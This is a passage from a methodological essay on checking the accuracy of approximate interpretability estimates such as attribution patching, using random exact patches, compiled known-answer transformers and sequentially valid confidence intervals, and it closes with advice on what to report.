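| 60 | 3 | 12.4% | 1,240 |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% | 100 |

This may be good enough for a claim about neurons in general, such as how many have a negligible effect. But it provides almost no evidence about the top ten, because the sample has only about a 6% chance of including any of them, and all ten could be among the 490 possible failures. A claim about ten particular neurons therefore needs exact measurements of all ten.

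Even those measurements don't show that these ten neurons have the largest effects. Suppose the method has badly underrated 20 important neurons among the 9,900 with the smallest estimates. Sixty random checks in that group would have only an 11% chance of finding any of them, and a 95% chance would require about 1,480 checks. The researcher can patch the remaining neurons in random groups, as Kramár and colleagues do, or claim only that these ten have large effects.

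One compromise is to sample the large and small estimates separately, then weight the results by the size of each group. If 6 of 30 checks fail among the 100 largest estimates and none of 30 fail among the other 9,900, the raw failure rate is 10%, but the weighted rate is only 0.2% because the group with the failures makes up 1% of the neurons. With no failures in 30 checks, the failure rate among the 9,900 could still be as high as 9.5%, or about 940 neurons. The weighted rate is the best single estimate, but reporting it without this bound would be misleading.

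### Models with a known answer

Exact patches measure what single components do, but they don't reveal the complete mechanism. Researchers can instead build a model whose mechanism they know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on a single position into MLPs, and operations that select and average over positions into attention heads.

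One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An MLP marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0, and an attention head averages the marks. For the input "xacx", the final output is 0.5. Changing the first mark from 1 to 0 lowers it to 0.25. Averaging is linear, so attribution patching should predict this change exactly, and any other result points to a bug.

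Compiled models are quite unlike trained ones. Each variable has its own reserved directions in the residual stream, and most of the weights are zero. Selection in RASP is all or nothing, so the compiled attention is probably saturated. This would make gradient estimates for queries and keys far too small. A method could therefore fail on a compiled model for reasons that matter less in a trained one.

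Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, offer a more realistic set of 86 small transformers. They trained 85 of them to carry out programs compiled with Tracr and one to carry out a simplified version of the IOI circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component of the transformer and then train the transformer to do three things:

- give the right output on ordinary inputs;
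- respond as the program does when an assigned component receives its activation from another input;
- keep its output unchanged when an unassigned component receives its activation from another input.

Gupta and colleagues introduced the third requirement. Without it, unassigned components still affected the output, so the supposed circuit was incomplete. They trained their main models until the second and third requirements held on every validation example.

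They then tested the circuits with other kinds of replacement. Only the assigned components mattered when they replaced activations with averages, but some unassigned components also mattered when they used zeros. They suggest that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider replacement with zeros unreliable. Either way, we know which components matter only for the interventions used in training and others that behave similarly.

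On 16 of these models, they measured how well several methods separate the edges of the known circuit from the rest. ACDC, which uses actual patches, did significantly better than attribution patching. Syed and colleagues had found the opposite on two of three tasks, but they judged the methods against circuits that people had worked out by hand.

The lack of a significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a version of attribution patching with integrated gradients is as good as ACDC because they found no significant difference between the two. But they also found no significant difference between the integrated-gradients version and edgewise subnetwork probing, which learns which edges to keep, and ACDC was significantly better than subnetwork probing. The integrated-gradients version can't be equal to both, so at least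 one of the non-significant comparisons must have missed a real difference. To claim that two methods are equivalent, a researcher needs an interval for the difference that is narrow enough to rule out any gap that matters.

Attribution patching's failure on the small models in Gupta and colleagues' benchmark is doubtful evidence that it would fail on the largest models. They describe the benchmark as a worst-case analysis, since a method that fails on these small models won't work on the largest ones. But they also found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores, and the small gradients alone could explain the failure. Success on these models doesn't transfer reliably either, because each model does only one task. Known-answer models are most useful for finding bugs and for learning under what conditions a method fails.

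### Looking at the results before the test is over

The bound of 4.9% assumes that the researcher decided on 60 checks in advance. Someone who looks at the results after every ten checks and stops when they seem good enough has several chances to stop on a lucky result, so an ordinary 95% interval will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (CIF; Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often the researcher looks and whenever the test ends.

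CIF first defines the quantity to measure as the average of a score between 0 and 1 over stated distributions of inputs and interventions. To validate an approximation, one can set the score to 1 when an estimate is out of tolerance and 0 otherwise.

A fidelity score can be misleading if it is reported without the distribution of interventions used to measure it, as one of Asiaee's experiments shows. Asiaee compared a classifier for handwritten digits with a simplified copy that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. He swapped activations between images in both networks and measured fidelity as how often their predictions agreed. For the best of four ways to simplify the network, they agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

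For a number of tests n fixed in advance, a standard interval extends

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

on either side of the observed average, where δ is the allowed chance of error. CIF's simplest interval for repeated looks replaces δ with 6δ/(π²n²). These smaller allowances add up to δ over all n, so the chance of an error at any look is at most δ. After 1,000 tests at 95% confidence, the interval widens from ±0.043 to ±0.095.

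A second method is based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that m is wrong. After a test with score B, the gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + λ(B − m)

where λ is a stake chosen before the test. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher can therefore reject m as soon as that happens, no matter how many times they have looked. The interval consists of all the values not yet rejected.

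The betting intervals narrow quickly when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, they often needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simpler intervals. In GPT-2 small, they needed 102 tests to establish that restoring a 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour on the IOI task, while the simpler intervals needed 1,875.

A bound that lets the researcher look at results along the way is looser. With Asiaee's betting rule, 60 checks without a failure give an upper bound of about 10.5% on the failure rate, more than twice the 4.9% for a fixed sample. If the researcher can commit to a sample size, the exact binomial bound is the better choice for pass-or-fail checks.

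CIF also lets the researcher test suspicious cases more often. Suppose a tenth of the components look suspicious, half of those fail, and none of the others do, so the true failure rate is 5%. If the researcher draws 70% of the checks from all components and 30% from the suspicious ones alone, suspicious components make up 37% of the sample and the raw failure rate is 18.5%. Multiplying each suspicious component's result by 0.1/0.37, the ratio of these components' share of the population to their share of the sample, brings the expected estimate back to 5%.

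This correction makes it safe to follow suspicions, but Asiaee's results don't show that doing so saves time. In a comparison with five random seeds, random sampling needed a median of 88 tests to show that a simplified network's fidelity was below 0.70, while two adaptive schemes needed 118 and 201. To show that another network's fidelity was at least 0.90, random sampling needed 1,217 tests and the adaptive schemes needed 1,708 and 3,800.

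A researcher who tries 20 versions of an estimate and reports the one that passes should correct for that selection by dividing the 5% chance of error by 20. This raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 60 checks with no failures from 4.9% to 9.5%.

The score also has to stay within fixed limits. In the GPT-2 experiment, Asiaee caps recovery at 100%, so a patch that overshoots to 150% counts as perfect. This is harmless if the claim is only that the circuit restores the behaviour, but it would hide large errors in a test of accuracy. Scoring each check as inside or outside a tolerance avoids this problem.

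### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use feature attribution. Several items apply to almost any approximation:

- the model and the exact output number that the study explains;
- the units that receive scores, such as pixels or patches, and any later processing, such as taking absolute values;
- the baseline, and what replaces a missing feature;
- the path or sampling scheme;
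- the number of steps or samples, the random seeds, and evidence that the results have settled.

They also ask for a sanity check, such as recomputing the attributions after randomising the model's weights. If the attributions hardly change, they can't reflect what the model has learned.

Before reporting that two methods disagree, a researcher should confirm that both explain the same output in the same units, compare their baselines and how they treat missing features, and measure each method's numerical error against a run that uses more computation. Only a difference that remains after these checks is a real disagreement between the methods.

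In one of their examples, Shapley values for a credit-risk model are calculated by averaging over 1,000 reference records drawn from the training data. The example describes the values as exact, with no sampling error, but they are exact only for those records. Repeating the calculation with another 1,000 would show how much the values depend on which records are drawn.

The checklist includes an error budget but not the details of a comparison with reference values. A report should also give the tolerance, when the researcher set it, how they selected the checks, how many failed, and the resulting bound. In the running example, these details take two sentences: "We patched 60 randomly chosen neurons out of 10,000, and all the estimates were within our preset tolerance of 0.05 (95% upper bound on the failure rate: 4.9%). We also patched all ten neurons named in our claim."

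### When checking costs as much as it saves

Researchers use approximations because reference values take a lot of computation, but checking a claim about the overall failure rate usually requires only a small fraction of it. The bound depends on the number of checks, not the number of estimates, so 60 random checks support the same 4.9% bound for 10,000 neurons as for 2.7 billion. In the running example, the 60 random patches and the ten for the top neurons take 0.7% of the computation needed to patch every neuron. If a study with many prompts makes a claim only about the average failure rate, it doesn't need 60 checks per prompt, because 60 neuron-prompt pairs drawn from the whole study are enough.

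The checks can also improve the results. Guided-AP uses the errors found in a few exact patches to correct the unchecked estimates, and Zhang and Wang's reliability score helps researchers decide where extra computation is most useful.

The objection is stronger for claims that allow no exceptions. Ruling out a single large error among 10,000 estimates would mean measuring nearly all of them, unless the error has a proven bound. Without such a bound, the researcher should weaken the claim or, if exact patches run quickly in batches, drop the approximation.

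When each reference value is a retraining run, even 60 runs may take too much compute. One option is to test a few large predictions instead of many small ones. The researcher can remove a whole group of training examples, retrain several times with and without it, and compare the average change with the predicted total. This tests the claim about that group, but errors in the individual scores can cancel out in the total. Another option is to run the full comparison on a smaller model.

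### When there is no reference value

Sometimes nobody can compute the reference value. For a robustness estimate, an attack and a proof may still give upper and lower bounds, respectively, on the true distance. For integrated gradients, the completeness gap can at least reveal an inaccurate numerical sum.

A smaller version of the problem may also have a reference value. The researcher can run the comparison on models of several sizes and see whether the error grows. If the median relative error is 3%, 5% and 9% on three increasingly large models, the researcher has no reason to expect 3% on an even larger fourth model. A flat trend is more encouraging, but applying it to the large model is still an assumption, which the researcher should state in the report.

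Comparing two approximations can help if they depend on different assumptions. If they disagree by more than the tolerance, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may fail in the same way. For example, two methods that use the gradient at the same point will both miss a component on the flat part of a softmax.

The researcher can also test many estimates at once. If 50 attention heads are each estimated to have no effect, the researcher can remove all 50 in one forward pass and check whether the output changes. A large change means that at least one estimate is wrong or that the effects are not additive. An unchanged output supports the estimates, though effects of opposite sign could have cancelled.

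If none of these tests is possible, researchers can still use the estimate to choose what to study next. They can report that the method ranked a component highly, but they shouldn't present the estimated size of the effect as a finding.
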